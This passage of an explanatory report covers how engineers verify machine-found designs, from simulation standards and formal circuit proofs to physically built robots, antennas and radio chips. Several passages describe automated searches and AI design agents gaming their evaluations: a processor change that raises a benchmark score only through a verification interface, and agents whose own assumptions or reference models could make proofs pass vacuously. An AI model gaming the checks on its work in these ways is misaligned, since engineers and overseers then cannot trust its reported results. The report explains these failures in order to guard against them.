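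Running a case with a known answer helps catch these errors, as does a basic check such as whether the reported force is greater than zero. A more careful search would not have caught them, because its score would still have come from the wrong problem, and a finer mesh would only have calculated the wrong quantity more accurately. Qwen 3.5 improved the single crown when people supplied the set-up, so a model's success at improving a design does not show that it can define the simulation.

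### How engineers decide whether to trust a simulation

Engineering standards distinguish verification, which checks whether the software solves its equations correctly, from validation, which checks whether the results match reality. Mesh convergence is part of verification, while validation requires measurements. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has separate standards for solid mechanics (V&V 10), fluid flow and heat transfer (V&V 20), and medical devices (V&V 40). ASME (2026) now calls the series VVUQ, adding "uncertainty quantification" to the name.

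Under V&V 20, engineers compare a simulated value S with a measured value D at one set of conditions, and allow for the uncertainty in both:

E = S − D

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The three uncertainties come from the numerical solution, the inputs and the measurement. Suppose a simulation of a pipe gives a pressure drop of 150 Pa and a test gives 141 Pa, with uncertainties of 2, 4 and 4 Pa respectively. Then E is 9 Pa and u_val is 6 Pa, so the model probably overestimates the pressure drop by between 3 and 15 Pa. If E had been only 4 Pa, the test could not have distinguished an error in the model from the uncertainty of the comparison.

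The same arithmetic applies to gains found by machine search. If the reported improvement is 3 Pa, this test offers little support for it unless the model's error is nearly the same for the old and new designs and so cancels out in the comparison.

Under V&V 40, the evidence needed to show that a model is credible increases with how heavily a decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration is closely related, according to the MDIC (2024), an American medical-device consortium. In a worked example from ASME, engineers use a simulation to identify which size of the metal tray in an artificial knee is most likely to fail, then put that size through a fatigue test. An error in the model could lead them to test the wrong size, but they still measure the strength of the tray they test.

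NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) applies the same idea in a grid that rates the consequences of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic, against the model's influence. Influence is negligible when there are ample tests of the real system and controlling when the model is the only evidence. A machine-found design supported only by simulation therefore has the highest influence rating, and NASA expects the full standard to apply if the consequences are moderate or worse.

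NASA also grades validation from 0 to 4. A simplified model can receive a grade for agreeing with a more detailed one, but that grade can't exceed the detailed model's own. For the stent, the check is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the full-deployment model predicts how real stents behave. That model's material parameters were calibrated, or fitted, to data from tests in which the metal was loaded back and forth. Calibration doesn't by itself show that the model predicts the behavior of a complete stent correctly.

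The standard requires engineers to report these grades but sets no minimum. It also lets them omit an estimate of uncertainty if they clearly state that they have none. Compliance shows that decision-makers know how good a simulation is, but a poor simulation can still comply.

### Unconventional designs

A model validated on ordinary designs may be wrong about an unusual one. NASA defines a model's domain of validation as the region of inputs in which its results have matched the reference data. Anyone who uses the model outside that region must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what likely consequences.

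It is often unclear whether a new shape falls outside the conditions in which a simulation is reliable. The laws of mechanics apply to any shape, but simulations also contain parts fitted to experiments, such as material curves and models of friction and turbulence. These are reliable only under conditions like those in the experiments. An engineer can't tell from how unusual a part looks whether its material stays within the tested range.

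For example, the material data for the stent model used in the search end at a strain of 0.177. Three elements of the original stent slightly exceeded that value, while the highest strain in the agent's best design was 0.114, so by this measure the redesign was better supported by data. In Tosca's run from the original stent, strain in one element reached 0.47. The model held stress constant beyond the end of the data, so strain could keep rising there without changing the stress that Tosca targeted.

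A new design can stay within the tested range and still fail in a new way. The 2 mm cantilever would have buckled even though the steel never exceeded its stress limit. Validation on conventional designs mostly tests a model's predictions of how those designs fail. Engineers can reduce this risk by looking for failure modes that the changes make more likely, such as buckling in thinner parts or contact between parts that have moved closer together. They should also measure at least one design close to the winner. For the stent, the most useful experiment would deploy the old and new versions side by side and compare the measured difference in damage with the predicted one.

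### Gravitational-wave detectors designed in simulation

Some machine-found designs, such as those for gravitational wave detectors, would be very expensive to test at full size. Gravitational waves are ripples in space, produced by events such as colliding black holes, that slightly change the lengths of a detector's arms. The American observatory LIGO detects the waves by splitting a laser beam between two arms 4 km long and recombining the light. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better arrangements of LIGO's lasers and mirrors.

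The search began with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that can represent many layouts, depending on how much light each component transmits. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 adjustable values. The algorithm improved thousands of random starting points and removed components that made no difference, which took about 1.5 million CPU-hours. Finesse, a program written mainly for gravitational-wave research, calculated each layout's sensitivity.

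The search found 50 layouts that outperformed LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector, although the paper's counts for the four frequency ranges add up to 59. Krenn and colleagues first strengthened this human baseline by optimising more than 50 of its settings for each frequency range, so that a new layout could not win merely because Voyager had not been tuned. At low frequencies, the best layout was up to 9.5 times as sensitive as the original Voyager but only 2.2 times as sensitive as the tuned version.

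Krenn and colleagues estimate that the detector could observe the aftermath of nearly 69 times as many collisions between neutron stars. An average improvement of 4.1 times in sensitivity would let it observe these events 4.1 times as far away, and so in a volume of space 4.1³ times as large. Because the estimate depends on the cube of the improvement, an error in the simulated sensitivity leads to a larger error in the number of events. If sensitivity actually improved 3 times, the detector would observe 27 times as many.

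To guard against several kinds of exploit, the researchers limited the power of the light striking each component and assumed realistic losses in the mirrors. They also calculated sensitivity at 100 frequencies, because fewer points often produced "pathological solutions". They then explained how several of the best layouts work in terms of known optics, which makes a software fault less likely as the source of the gain. Most of the layouts they examined send laser light into the arms from the side, whereas LIGO uses a central beam splitter. The best broadband design needs two 36-watt lasers instead of Voyager's single 152-watt laser.

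However, the published evidence for these detectors comes from simulation. The main comparisons include quantum noise and laser noise but not thermal noise, one of Voyager's main limitations, which Krenn and colleagues analysed separately. The score also does not account for how hard it would be to hold all the mirrors in the positions the design assumes. Finesse probably describes each component well, because the components are familiar. The greatest uncertainty is how they would behave together in an untried arrangement. Krenn and colleagues say that most of the layouts would not require extreme changes to LIGO's existing sites. A small laboratory version of the side-lit arms could test the unfamiliar part of the design before anyone altered a 4 km detector.

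## Formal proof that a machine-found circuit does its job

Engineers can check a digital circuit more thoroughly than a stent or a gravitational-wave detector. Every signal in it stands for 0 or 1, so they can describe the circuit in logic and use software to prove that its output is correct for every possible input. Chip designers call this formal verification. A search can discard any candidate that fails it, however good the candidate's score.

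### Checking every input at once

When a search rewrites an existing circuit, the original can serve as the specification. Equivalence checking then establishes whether the old and new circuits always give the same outputs.

A one-bit adder is a small example. It adds three bits, a, b and c, where c is the carry from the column to the right, and produces a sum bit and a new carry bit. Both versions below calculate the sum as a XOR b XOR c, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ. They calculate the carry differently:

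- old: carry = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)
- new: carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND x), with x = a XOR b

The new version reuses x, which the sum already needs, so the whole adder takes five two-input gates instead of seven. The check has four steps:

1. Connect both circuits to the same three inputs.
2. Feed each pair of matching outputs into an XOR gate, which gives 1 if they differ.
3. Combine those results with an OR gate into one signal, D.
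4. Ask a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, for values of a, b and c that make D equal 1.

If a and b are both 1, both circuits produce a carry of 1. If a and b are both 0, both produce a carry of 0, and if a and b differ, both produce a carry equal to c. The solver therefore returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no input can make the circuits produce different outputs.

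Suppose a search saves another gate by using carry = (a AND b) OR c. This is right for seven of the eight possible inputs. The solver would return the exception, a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, for which the circuit outputs 3 instead of 1.

Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 585 years. A solver instead fixes a few signals and works out the consequences, and each contradiction it finds can rule out a huge group of inputs. Docs.rs' *rvsail* documents an open tool that compares processor circuits with the official definition of RISC-V, a free instruction set (the list of operations that a processor must carry out). In its example run, the solver took 23 milliseconds to check an encryption instruction with two 32-bit inputs, and 312 milliseconds to check all 20 instructions.

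Other circuits, especially those that multiply, are much harder for solvers, so engineers divide the proof into parts. SemiWiki describes how the ARC group did this for a convolution accelerator, a circuit for neural networks. For each part, such as the multiplication stage, they assumed that the circuit and a reference program in C received the same inputs and proved that the outputs matched. Finally, they checked the assembled parts.

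### Removing bits from a Google processor

According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve proposed a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits from a highly optimised arithmetic circuit for multiplying matrices. The rewrite had to pass "robust verification methods" before the circuit could go into one of Google's TPUs. Google DeepMind does not name those methods, but equivalence checking is the usual choice when a rewrite should leave a circuit's function unchanged.

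A bit that looks unnecessary may still be needed. For example, a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit signed numbers, each between −128 and 127, requires a 16-bit result for only one input pair. The product −128 × −128 is 16,384, and a signed 15-bit result can hold only values from −16,384 to 16,383. Without the sixteenth bit, the circuit gives −16,384 for that pair and the right answer for the other 65,535 pairs.

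Suppose a circuit takes two signed 8-bit numbers and gives a wrong output only when both are −128. A test with 10,000 random pairs would miss this fault 86% of the time. With 16-bit inputs, a fault in a single pair affects one pair in 4.3 billion, and even a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. A search that rewards smaller circuits and checks them only by random testing would keep the faulty circuit if it was smaller and passed the test. A formal equivalence check covers every possible input, so it would find the fault and return the pair −128 and −128 as a counterexample.

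The shorter circuit might still be usable. Some neural-network software keeps its weights between −127 and 127, so the bad pair never occurs. An engineer can add that range to the proof as an assumption, and the solver will then confirm that the sixteenth bit is unnecessary. If a later version of the software allows −128, the proof will no longer apply, and the unchanged circuit will be wrong for that pair.

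In 2026 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it into the silicon. Proof is particularly useful for such a circuit because it lets engineers rely on the circuit's function without first understanding why it works.

Although the 2025 rewrite was correct and Google adopted it, it may have made little difference to the finished chip. AlphaEvolve's technical paper reports that the software that later converted the circuit description into gates independently found the same saving.

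### Circuits with memory

An adder's output depends only on its present inputs, but a processor also stores information from one clock cycle to the next. A fault may appear only after a long series of events. Bounded model checking looks for such faults within a fixed number of cycles, k. It describes k cycles in a single formula and passes that formula to a solver:

start(s₀) AND step(s₀, s₁) AND … AND step(s₍ₖ₋₁₎, sₖ) AND (bad(s₀) OR … OR bad(sₖ))

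Here each s is the complete contents of the circuit's memory at one moment, "start" describes the permitted starting states, "step" what the circuit can do in one cycle, and "bad" the fault. A solution is a sequence of states that leads from a permitted start to the fault. If there is no solution, no sequence of inputs can cause the fault within k cycles.

Suppose a queue has room for eight items and accepts at most one per cycle. Its designer forgot to make it refuse new items when full, so a ninth item overwrites the first. A check that starts from an empty queue will miss the fault unless it covers at least nine cycles.

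A full proof covers any number of cycles, usually by induction. The engineer proves that the queue starts with at most eight items and that, if it holds at most eight before a cycle, it still does afterward. Both parts hold for a correct queue, so it can never overflow. The faulty queue fails the second part because it can accept another item when full.

Induction is harder to use than this example suggests. The second part covers every state that satisfies the property, including some that the circuit never enters, so it can fail for a correct design. Someone then has to find and prove extra facts that exclude those states. A bounded check avoids this work, but it is a full proof only if the circuit can reach all of its possible states within k cycles.

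Size limits both methods. A block with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) conceivable states. *Maximizing Formal ROI through Accelerated IP Verification Sign off* reports that one chip-design team later found no missed bugs in any block it had formally verified. The team had used formal methods only on small, targeted areas and had simulated most of its logic. The lack of missed bugs is encouraging, but the team had picked blocks that suited the method, and those may have been easier to get right.

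### A search with a formal gate

In 2026 an open project called auto-arch-tournament made formal verification part of its search for a faster processor. Its developer, quoted by Feedbagel, wanted to know whether an automated research loop would work outside machine learning. The project borrowed its method from autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes some code, measures the result and keeps the improvements.

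AI Beat (2026) describes the set-up. The search began with a simple RISC-V core that had no caches and no branch predictor, the circuit that guesses which instruction comes next. One agent proposed changes and another edited the circuit description, with three attempts running in parallel. Each candidate then went through four checks:

1. formal verification against the RISC-V specification
2. simulation alongside a reference model, to compare their behaviour
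3. a complete layout for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, to find the clock speed
4. CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors

The loop kept a candidate only if it was correct and raised the CoreMark score. In just under ten hours, it accepted 10 of 73 proposals. The other 63 include incorrect designs and correct ones that were no faster, but AI Beat gives no breakdown.

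| | Starting core | Final core | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreMark iterations per second | 301 | 577 | +92% |
| Clock speed | 135 MHz | 199 MHz | +47% |
| Iterations per second per MHz | 2.23 | 2.90 | +30% |

The final core also used 40% less of the FPGA's logic. One accepted change moved division out of the main arithmetic unit, and another added a simple branch predictor. Formal verification is a good way to decide whether to accept such changes, because they should affect how quickly instructions finish but not their results.

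The formal check was probably bounded, because the core outputs its finished instructions through RVFI, the interface of an open verification framework that relies mainly on bounded model checking. Such checks typically cover tens of cycles, while a single CoreMark iteration on the starting core took about 450,000. The bounded check covers every input, but only for a short time, so the simulation in the second step is still useful for testing a few inputs over much longer runs.

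The proof is not evidence for the 92%. The starting core was a textbook design that nobody had tuned, so AI Beat's comparison with VexRiscv, a well-optimised open core, is more informative. The final core was 56% faster than VexRiscv overall and 13% faster per MHz. The same benchmark was used to choose changes and to measure the result, so the gain on other programs could be smaller. FPGA clock speeds vary somewhat between layout runs, so the search may have accepted some changes because of a lucky run.

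One of the ten accepted changes divided a counter into segments in RVFI, an interface that engineers normally remove from a finished processor. The change apparently raised the measured score, but it would probably do nothing for a core without the interface. A formal check cannot detect this kind of gain, because the core still gives correct answers.

The developer concluded that "the verifier is not commodity", meaning that the checks were harder to build than the agent loop. The project was fortunate that RISC-V has a public specification that neither the agent nor the developer wrote.

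### Redwood and the problem of a single author

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, has an AI platform that can both generate chip designs and verify them, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company's first large demonstration was Redwood, a chip for running AI models with low power and little delay.

According to *Redwood* (2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification. In under two weeks the system produced everything below it: the circuit description, the simulation test environments, the formal proofs and the chip's software. It could also check a changed specification and put the new design on hardware within 48 hours.

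Every block reached 95% coverage through a combination of commercial tools, the company's own formal engine and tests on hardware. In chip testing, coverage is the share of listed items, such as lines of code or combinations of events, that the checks have exercised, so 95% coverage does not mean that the system proved 95% of the chip correct. For example, a single test of 2 × 3 exercises the only line of a simple multiplier and gives 100% line coverage, even if the circuit gets −128 × −128 wrong.

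An equivalence check can also miss an error when one system writes both the design and its checks. Suppose the specification requires 8-bit addition that stops at the maximum, so that 200 + 100 gives 255, but the system produces a design in which the total wraps round to 44. If it repeats the mistake in the reference model, the check will succeed for all 65,536 pairs of inputs. The errors are perfectly correlated, as when two simulators share a fault, so comparing the design with the model cannot reveal them.

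An assumption can also make a proof worthless. If the agent's assumptions exclude every input on which the circuit fails, the solver won't find the failures, and if the assumptions contradict one another, the proof will succeed for any circuit. Engineers can guard against this by planting known faults in the design to see whether the checks find them, and by keeping the specification and assumptions where the design agent cannot edit them.

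Proofs that a system writes for its own circuit are still useful, because they catch any error it makes in the circuit but not in the reference model. Redwood also has some evidence beyond its proofs, since a smaller version on an FPGA runs language models with billions of parameters, which a badly broken design could not do. However, neural networks tolerate small errors, so a rare arithmetic fault could go unnoticed.

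Redwood's reported performance per watt is 3.4 times that of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano*, explains that this compares a measured NVIDIA product with a projection of Redwood's performance in Samsung's 8-nanometre process. The existing version runs on an FPGA at 250 MHz. Even a complete proof of the circuit's logic would not reduce the uncertainty in that projection.

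*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing a group of AI agents went from empty code repositories to a design ready for manufacture in five weeks of evenings and weekends. Expert teams had needed years for earlier verified systems, such as the operating-system kernel seL4. The paper states exactly how strongly each layer was verified, from the application down to the chip. This is a better way to report such work than a single phrase like "verified end to end", because it lets readers find the weakest layer.

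### What proof can and cannot support in Frostbite

Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) announced a general-purpose processor that the company describes as discovered, designed and verified end to end by its AI systems. Frostbite has a new instruction set based on interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph. The processor runs the program by rewriting certain pairs of connected nodes, called active pairs. These pairs never overlap, so the processor can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and get the same result.

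A conventional processor uses complex circuits to determine which instructions it can safely run at the same time. In an interaction net, the connections already contain that information. Frostbite spreads the work over small processing tiles, and idle tiles take work from busy neighbours.

The reported result is 4.59 times the performance per watt of what Architect Labs calls a modern superscalar core. The company won't name that core, for legal reasons. *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as a dual-issue, in-order design, which can start two instructions per cycle but only in the order the program lists them. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) compares it to the small cores that handle background tasks in phones. Such a core is slow, but it is a reasonable baseline for efficiency because phone makers use small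 cores to save energy. However, nobody outside the company can check how well the core was set up without knowing its name.

The 4.59 is a geometric mean over 25 programs. Agents could use ten of them to tune the design, and on those the lead was 6.02 times. On the 15 held-out programs it was 3.83 times. The two figures combine as

(6.02¹⁰ × 3.83¹⁵)^(1/25) ≈ 4.59

3.83 is the better estimate for a program that the agents never saw. Part of the drop may come from tuning and part from differences between the two sets of programs. Architect Labs also made some programs up to 64 times smaller than the benchmark versions they followed, so the lead could differ on full-sized data.

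All 25 results also depend on power models, because no one has manufactured the chip. Testing on held-out programs would not reveal an error in those models. If Frostbite used 50% more power than predicted, and the reference core's figure was right, the 3.83 would fall to about 2.6. The error would have to be nearly fourfold to remove the whole lead, so some advantage over this particular core seems likely to remain.

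Neither Faisal nor TechSpot reports which properties of Frostbite the company proved. The table shows what a proof could contribute to different claims about the processor.

| Claim | What could support it |
|---|---|
| The circuit carries out each instruction as specified | formal proof |
| Two tiles never process the same piece of work | formal proof |
| A program finishes in a given number of cycles | simulation of the circuit, or a proof for simple cases |
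| The chip runs at 500 MHz | timing analysis of the layout, then measurement |
| It does 3.83 times as much work per watt | power models, then measurement |
| It stays cool enough | thermal analysis, then measurement |

Frostbite's clock speed illustrates the difference between the first row and the fourth. Faisal reports that the design reached 800 MHz when software first converted it into gates for a 7-nanometre process, but only 500 MHz in the final layout, which accounts for the lengths of the wires. A proof that the circuit follows its instruction set would have been equally valid at both stages. Similarly, the five-gate adder is equivalent to the seven-gate version, but its carry may arrive later because XOR gates are usually slower than AND gates.

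Equivalence checking does not account for how often signals switch or how much wire they drive, and power depends on both. Heat depends on where that power is concentrated and on the chip's packaging.

A correctness proof for Frostbite would also be less independent than one for a RISC-V core. Architect Labs wrote the processor's system model in its own specification language, and no outside body has defined what the new instructions should do. A proof could show that the circuit matches the model even if both contain the same mistake.

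Running ordinary programs partly checks for such mistakes. The 25 programs include SHA-256, a standard calculation with published correct answers, and LZ4 decompression, which must restore the original file exactly. An incorrectly executed instruction would probably corrupt at least one of these results. The company also plans to let anyone run programs on an FPGA version of Frostbite, which would test the design on inputs that neither the company's agents nor its engineers chose. These tests would not settle the efficiency claim, because an FPGA and a 7-nanometre chip use very different amounts of power.

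## Designs that were built and measured

Frostbite's efficiency figures will remain predictions until someone manufactures the chip and measures its power. A measurement of a finished object includes every physical effect that a simulator or a proof might leave out. Engineers have tested machine-found designs this way since the 1990s. Two early cases show what a physical test can establish and how a search can exploit one.

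### An antenna in orbit and a circuit tied to its chip

In March 2006 NASA launched the three small satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission. Each carried an antenna, found by evolutionary search, that looked like a badly bent paper clip. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden had described each candidate antenna as a list of instructions for extending and turning a wire. An electromagnetic simulator scored each candidate on how well it sent signals in the required directions and how little power it reflected back into the transmitter.

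NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit after the search had produced its first antenna, so they had to send their signals in different directions from those first planned. The team changed the objective, ran the search again and had a new antenna in about a month. Engineers built and measured it on the ground before the flight.

A contractor had also designed a conventional helical antenna for the same satellites, which provided a serious human baseline. Lohn, Hornby and Linden reported an efficiency of 38% with two conventional antennas, 80% with one of each kind and 93% with two evolved ones. The satellites completed their three-month mission, which showed that the evolved antenna could survive a launch and work in space, but NASA did not fly the helical pair for comparison.

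The simulator was reliable here partly because a bare metal wire is simple to model. Well-tested equations predict its behaviour from its shape, and there are no joints or friction to approximate.

In an experiment published in 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary search to configure a 10 × 10 block of cells in the corner of an FPGA so that it could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The circuit had no clock to time the signals. Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip rather than in a simulator, playing it both tones and scoring its output. After a few thousand generations, one circuit separated the tones almost perfectly.

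Thompson found that some of the circuit's cells had no wired path to the output. Yet the circuit performed worse when he held those cells at a fixed value, so they were probably affecting their neighbours through the power supply or stray electric fields. The circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip. It worked over a range of about 10 °C, roughly the range it was exposed to during the search.

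Every score in this experiment was a true measurement, but Thompson took them all on one chip in one room. The search could use any peculiarity of that chip, much as Bird and Layzell's search used radio waves from nearby computers. Thompson later scored candidates on several chips at different temperatures, and the resulting circuits depended much less on a particular chip. This is robust optimisation in hardware, because a design that relies on one chip's quirks scores badly on the others.

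### Fifteen robots that passed in simulation and failed on the course

Nehme and colleagues provide the most detailed recent comparison of simulation and reality. Their language-model agents designed small motorised robots from snap-together parts to cross ten obstacles, including a ramp, a wall, a seesaw and a rope. Each obstacle had three levels of difficulty. People then built the robots by hand and ran them on physical copies of the simulated courses. The robots had no sensors and followed a timed list of motor commands, so they could not correct for a slipping wheel.

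The sim-to-real gap is the chance that a design that passes in simulation fails when built. Engineers can estimate it by building designs that passed and counting the failures. In these tests, each robot had up to three filmed tries, and one crossing counted as a success. The 15 robots that passed in the first simulator, which was based on public part data, failed all 44 of their real tries. If new designs had an 18% chance of crossing, 15 in a row would fail only about 5% of the time, so the true gap was very probably above 80%.

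The films showed tyres slipping on the boards, long frames sagging, joints pulling apart and gears lifting away from each other. Simple errors in the part data caused some of these problems. In the simulator, a friction pin, which holds two beams at an angle, resisted turning until the torque reached 24.5 N·mm. A real pin gave way at about 4.5 N·mm. At the end of a 10 cm arm, the simulated pin would hold 25 g, while the real one holds less than 5 g. A search using this simulator could design legs and arms that would fold under their own weight when built.

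### How an agent corrected the simulator

Nehme and colleagues gave the job of improving the simulator to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It first requested bench tests, most of which needed only the parts, a board and some weights. People hung bricks from joints until they gave way, and tilted a course board until a plain brick slid. The coefficient of friction follows from the angle at which it slides:

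μ = tan 23° ≈ 0.42

A car with tyres slid at 23° in one orientation but at 15° in the other, which corresponds to a coefficient of only 0.27.

The agent then compared films of real runs with simulations of the same robots at matching times. It adjusted the simulator's settings and added missing physical effects.

| Seen on the real course | Added to the simulator |
|---|---|
| The battery box came off on a steep ramp | Stud joints that release when overloaded |
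| A stack of batteries peeled off on the steps | Joints that peel apart gradually |
| The motor whined but the wheels never turned | Loosely built gear pairs that slip |
| Cars rocked onto their free middle wheels over the gap | Axles that rub under load |

The agent fitted the simulator to one set of films and checked each change to the simulator on another. It kept a change only if the simulator reproduced the first set and its predictions still held on the second. The final version correctly predicted 35 of 38 filmed runs, including 9 of the 10 in the second set.

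That 90% is probably too high, because the second set was also used to decide which changes to keep. The simulator also correctly predicted 20 of the 22 robots from the first round of building, but the agent had fitted it to films of those robots. A better test was to have agents design new robots with the corrected simulator, and then to build the ones that passed.

### How many simulated passes held

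Four agents took part, running on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Of the 86 robots that passed in simulation and counted toward the results, 57 (66%) crossed the real course.

| Level | Passed in simulation | Crossed for real | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 30 | 23% |
| 2 | 28 | 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 19 | 8 | 58% |
| All | 86 | 57 | 34% |

Across the two easier levels, 73% of passes held. With so few robots, the difference between levels 1 and 2 could be due to chance, but the drop at level 3 is probably too large for that. Harder obstacles leave less margin, so a small error in grip or timing is more likely to stop a robot.

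The simulator had correctly predicted 35 of 38 runs, but it was wrong about a third of the new designs that it passed. The 35 correct predictions included robots that failed both in simulation and on the course, while the 86 new designs had all passed in simulation. Agents had revised those designs until they passed, so the designs were more likely to depend on the simulator's remaining errors.

Failures among the built robots were rarely bad luck on one try, because most robots either crossed fairly dependably or could not cross at all. At levels 1 and 2, 127 of 188 tries (68%) succeeded. If every robot had that chance independently on each try, about 97% would have crossed at least once in three tries, but only 73% did. The other 18 robots account for at least 41 of the 61 failed tries, so the robots that crossed at least once succeeded on between 86% and 95% of their tries.

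Nehme and colleagues built each design once, which makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from the robot's design or its assembly. Among the causes of failure, they list uneven assembly, drivetrains built too tight, flexing frames, parts that worked loose, and small differences between the real and simulated courses. Robots with fewer pieces tended to do better, and each extra piece gives the builder another chance to make a mistake. The median passing robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the leanest robot that passed the same task.

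Opus 5.5 both corrected the simulator and designed robots in it, but the results show no sign that this gave it an advantage. At levels 1 and 2, 12 of its 18 passing robots crossed, compared with 37 of 49 for the other three agents.

The overall gap of 34% probably understates the gap for designs that a search has optimised harder. Once an agent had a passing robot, it was given further tasks to make the robot as light or as fast as possible. Agents cut the mass to between 52 and 70% of the original, mostly by removing structure that the simulator did not show to be necessary. Nobody built those robots for the study. Selection theory suggests that they would hold up less well, since a robot with no spare structure has less protection against an error in the simulated strength of a joint.

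Among the robots that crossed, simulated and real crossing times had a rank correlation of 0.78 over 48 designs. That is high enough to separate fast robots from slow ones, but not to rank robots with similar times.

The gap does not count good designs that the simulator rejected, so a very pessimistic simulator could have a gap close to zero just by rejecting nearly everything. Nehme and colleagues did not build individual robots that failed in simulation, so they can't say how many good ones their simulator rejected. Four robots that had to attempt all ten obstacles provide a little evidence. They crossed 5, 3, 6 and 5 obstacles in simulation and 6, 2, 5 and 6 in reality, so two of them did better on the real courses.

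### Redesign after a filmed failure

Nehme and colleagues sent each real failure at levels 1 and 2 back to the agent that had designed the robot. The agent had to complete four steps:

1. It watched the films beside the simulation and recorded where they began to differ, and which part was responsible.
2. It could change its own copy of the simulator slightly, but only if the failed robot then failed in simulation too.
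3. It redesigned the robot until it passed again. The new version also had to pass at least three of five further runs, with random changes to motor speed, motor strength and other uncertain values.
4. People built the new robot and ran it on the same course.

A robot with spoked wheels crossed a row of bumps in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. Opus 5.5 lowered the simulation's friction coefficient between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot got stuck too. Opus 5.5 then replaced the wheels with slowly turning wheel-legs, and the new robot crossed.

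The agent tried to redesign the 18 robots that failed. Thirteen of the redesigns crossed, four failed again, and for the remaining robot the agent found no redesign that passed all the simulated checks. The share of tasks with a working robot rose from 73% (49 of 67) to 93% (62 of 67).

The 93% success rate includes second attempts, so the sim-to-real gap for a single design is larger than 7%. Of the 17 redesigned robots built, 13 (76%) crossed. That is close to the 73% for the first designs, although the redesigns faced courses on which an earlier robot had already failed. At these rates, an engineer should still expect about one in four new designs that pass in simulation to fail when built.

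Several things could have produced the recoveries. The films showed the agents what had gone wrong, the changes to the simulator let them test a repair, and the extra runs favoured designs with more margin. Rebuilding alone might also have fixed a badly assembled robot. Nehme and colleagues attribute most of the gain to redesign after watching the failure, but they did not measure each contribution separately. They could have done so by rebuilding some failed robots unchanged and letting some agents redesign without the films.

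When a robot failed partway across, the agents usually replaced the mechanism, and all seven replacements crossed. When a robot barely started, they usually adjusted the existing machine, and five of the seven adjusted robots crossed. These numbers are small, but they suggest the agents were responding to what the films showed.

Over the whole study, people built 135 robots from about 13,000 pieces in an estimated 240 hours. The 135 include the robots used to correct the simulator, the four all-obstacle robots and the redesigns. Agents simulated 12,774 different robots, about 95 for each one built. Physical tests are too slow to replace the simulator at that scale, but a few dozen were enough to find errors that had made its earlier passes worthless.

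The study compared the agents mainly with random search and a genetic algorithm, and never with human designers. Nehme and colleagues say that stronger search methods may exist. The real crossings are good evidence that agents can design working machines, but they don't show whether an experienced hobbyist would have built better ones.

### Radio chips that look like QR codes

Claims to beat human experts are more common for radio-frequency chips, which send and receive the signals in phones, car radar and satellites. At these frequencies, the metal shapes on a chip affect the circuits they connect, so engineers have to design both together. According to *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025), engineers usually start from a known shape, such as a coil, and adjust it by trial and error.

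Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University uses inverse design, in which a person specifies the behaviour and a computer finds a shape that produces it. The slowest part of such a search is electromagnetic simulation, which calculates how waves travel through a metal pattern. A surrogate avoids most of this work:

1. The software divides an area of the chip into small squares, or pixels, each either metal or empty.
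2. A conventional simulator calculates how many different patterns behave. For each pair of connections, it finds how much of an incoming wave passes from one to the other.
3. A neural network learns to predict those values directly from the pattern.
4. A search looks for a pattern whose predicted values match the specification.

The Princeton group combined this method with reinforcement learning, which chooses the circuit's arrangement and component values. The inverse-design stage then creates the metal structures between the components, and the output is a layout ready for a chip factory. Toohey (2026), in *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, summarises an article by Sengupta in which a generative model produces one of these metal structures in about six minutes.

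Small errors in the surrogate can matter. Suppose a transistor turns 40% of its electrical power into a radio signal, which a metal structure then carries to the antenna. If the surrogate predicts that the wave keeps 95% of its amplitude, the structure should pass 0.95², or about 90%, of the power, for a predicted overall efficiency of 36%. If the wave actually keeps 90% of its amplitude, only 81% of the power gets through and the efficiency is 32%. Because of such errors, a search can also select designs that the surrogate overrates, but designers can cheaply check the chosen design in a conventional simulator before paying to manufacture it.

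The Princeton group had chips made in silicon and measured them, which tests the surrogate and the conventional simulator together. This is good evidence that the method produces working chips. Toohey reports that the group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, but gives no measurements to support the comparison. That claim needs more detail, because designers can trade one of these qualities for another. For example, an amplifier that covers a wider band than another may deliver less power at each frequency.

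A fair comparison would use human-designed amplifiers made with a similar manufacturing process for a similar frequency band, and report all three measurements for each. It would also show the simulated values beside the measured ones. A chip that beat the human baseline by 10% but fell 15% short of its simulation would still be the better design, but engineers would have reason to distrust the simulator's prediction for the next one.

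### Searching radio chips without a surrogate

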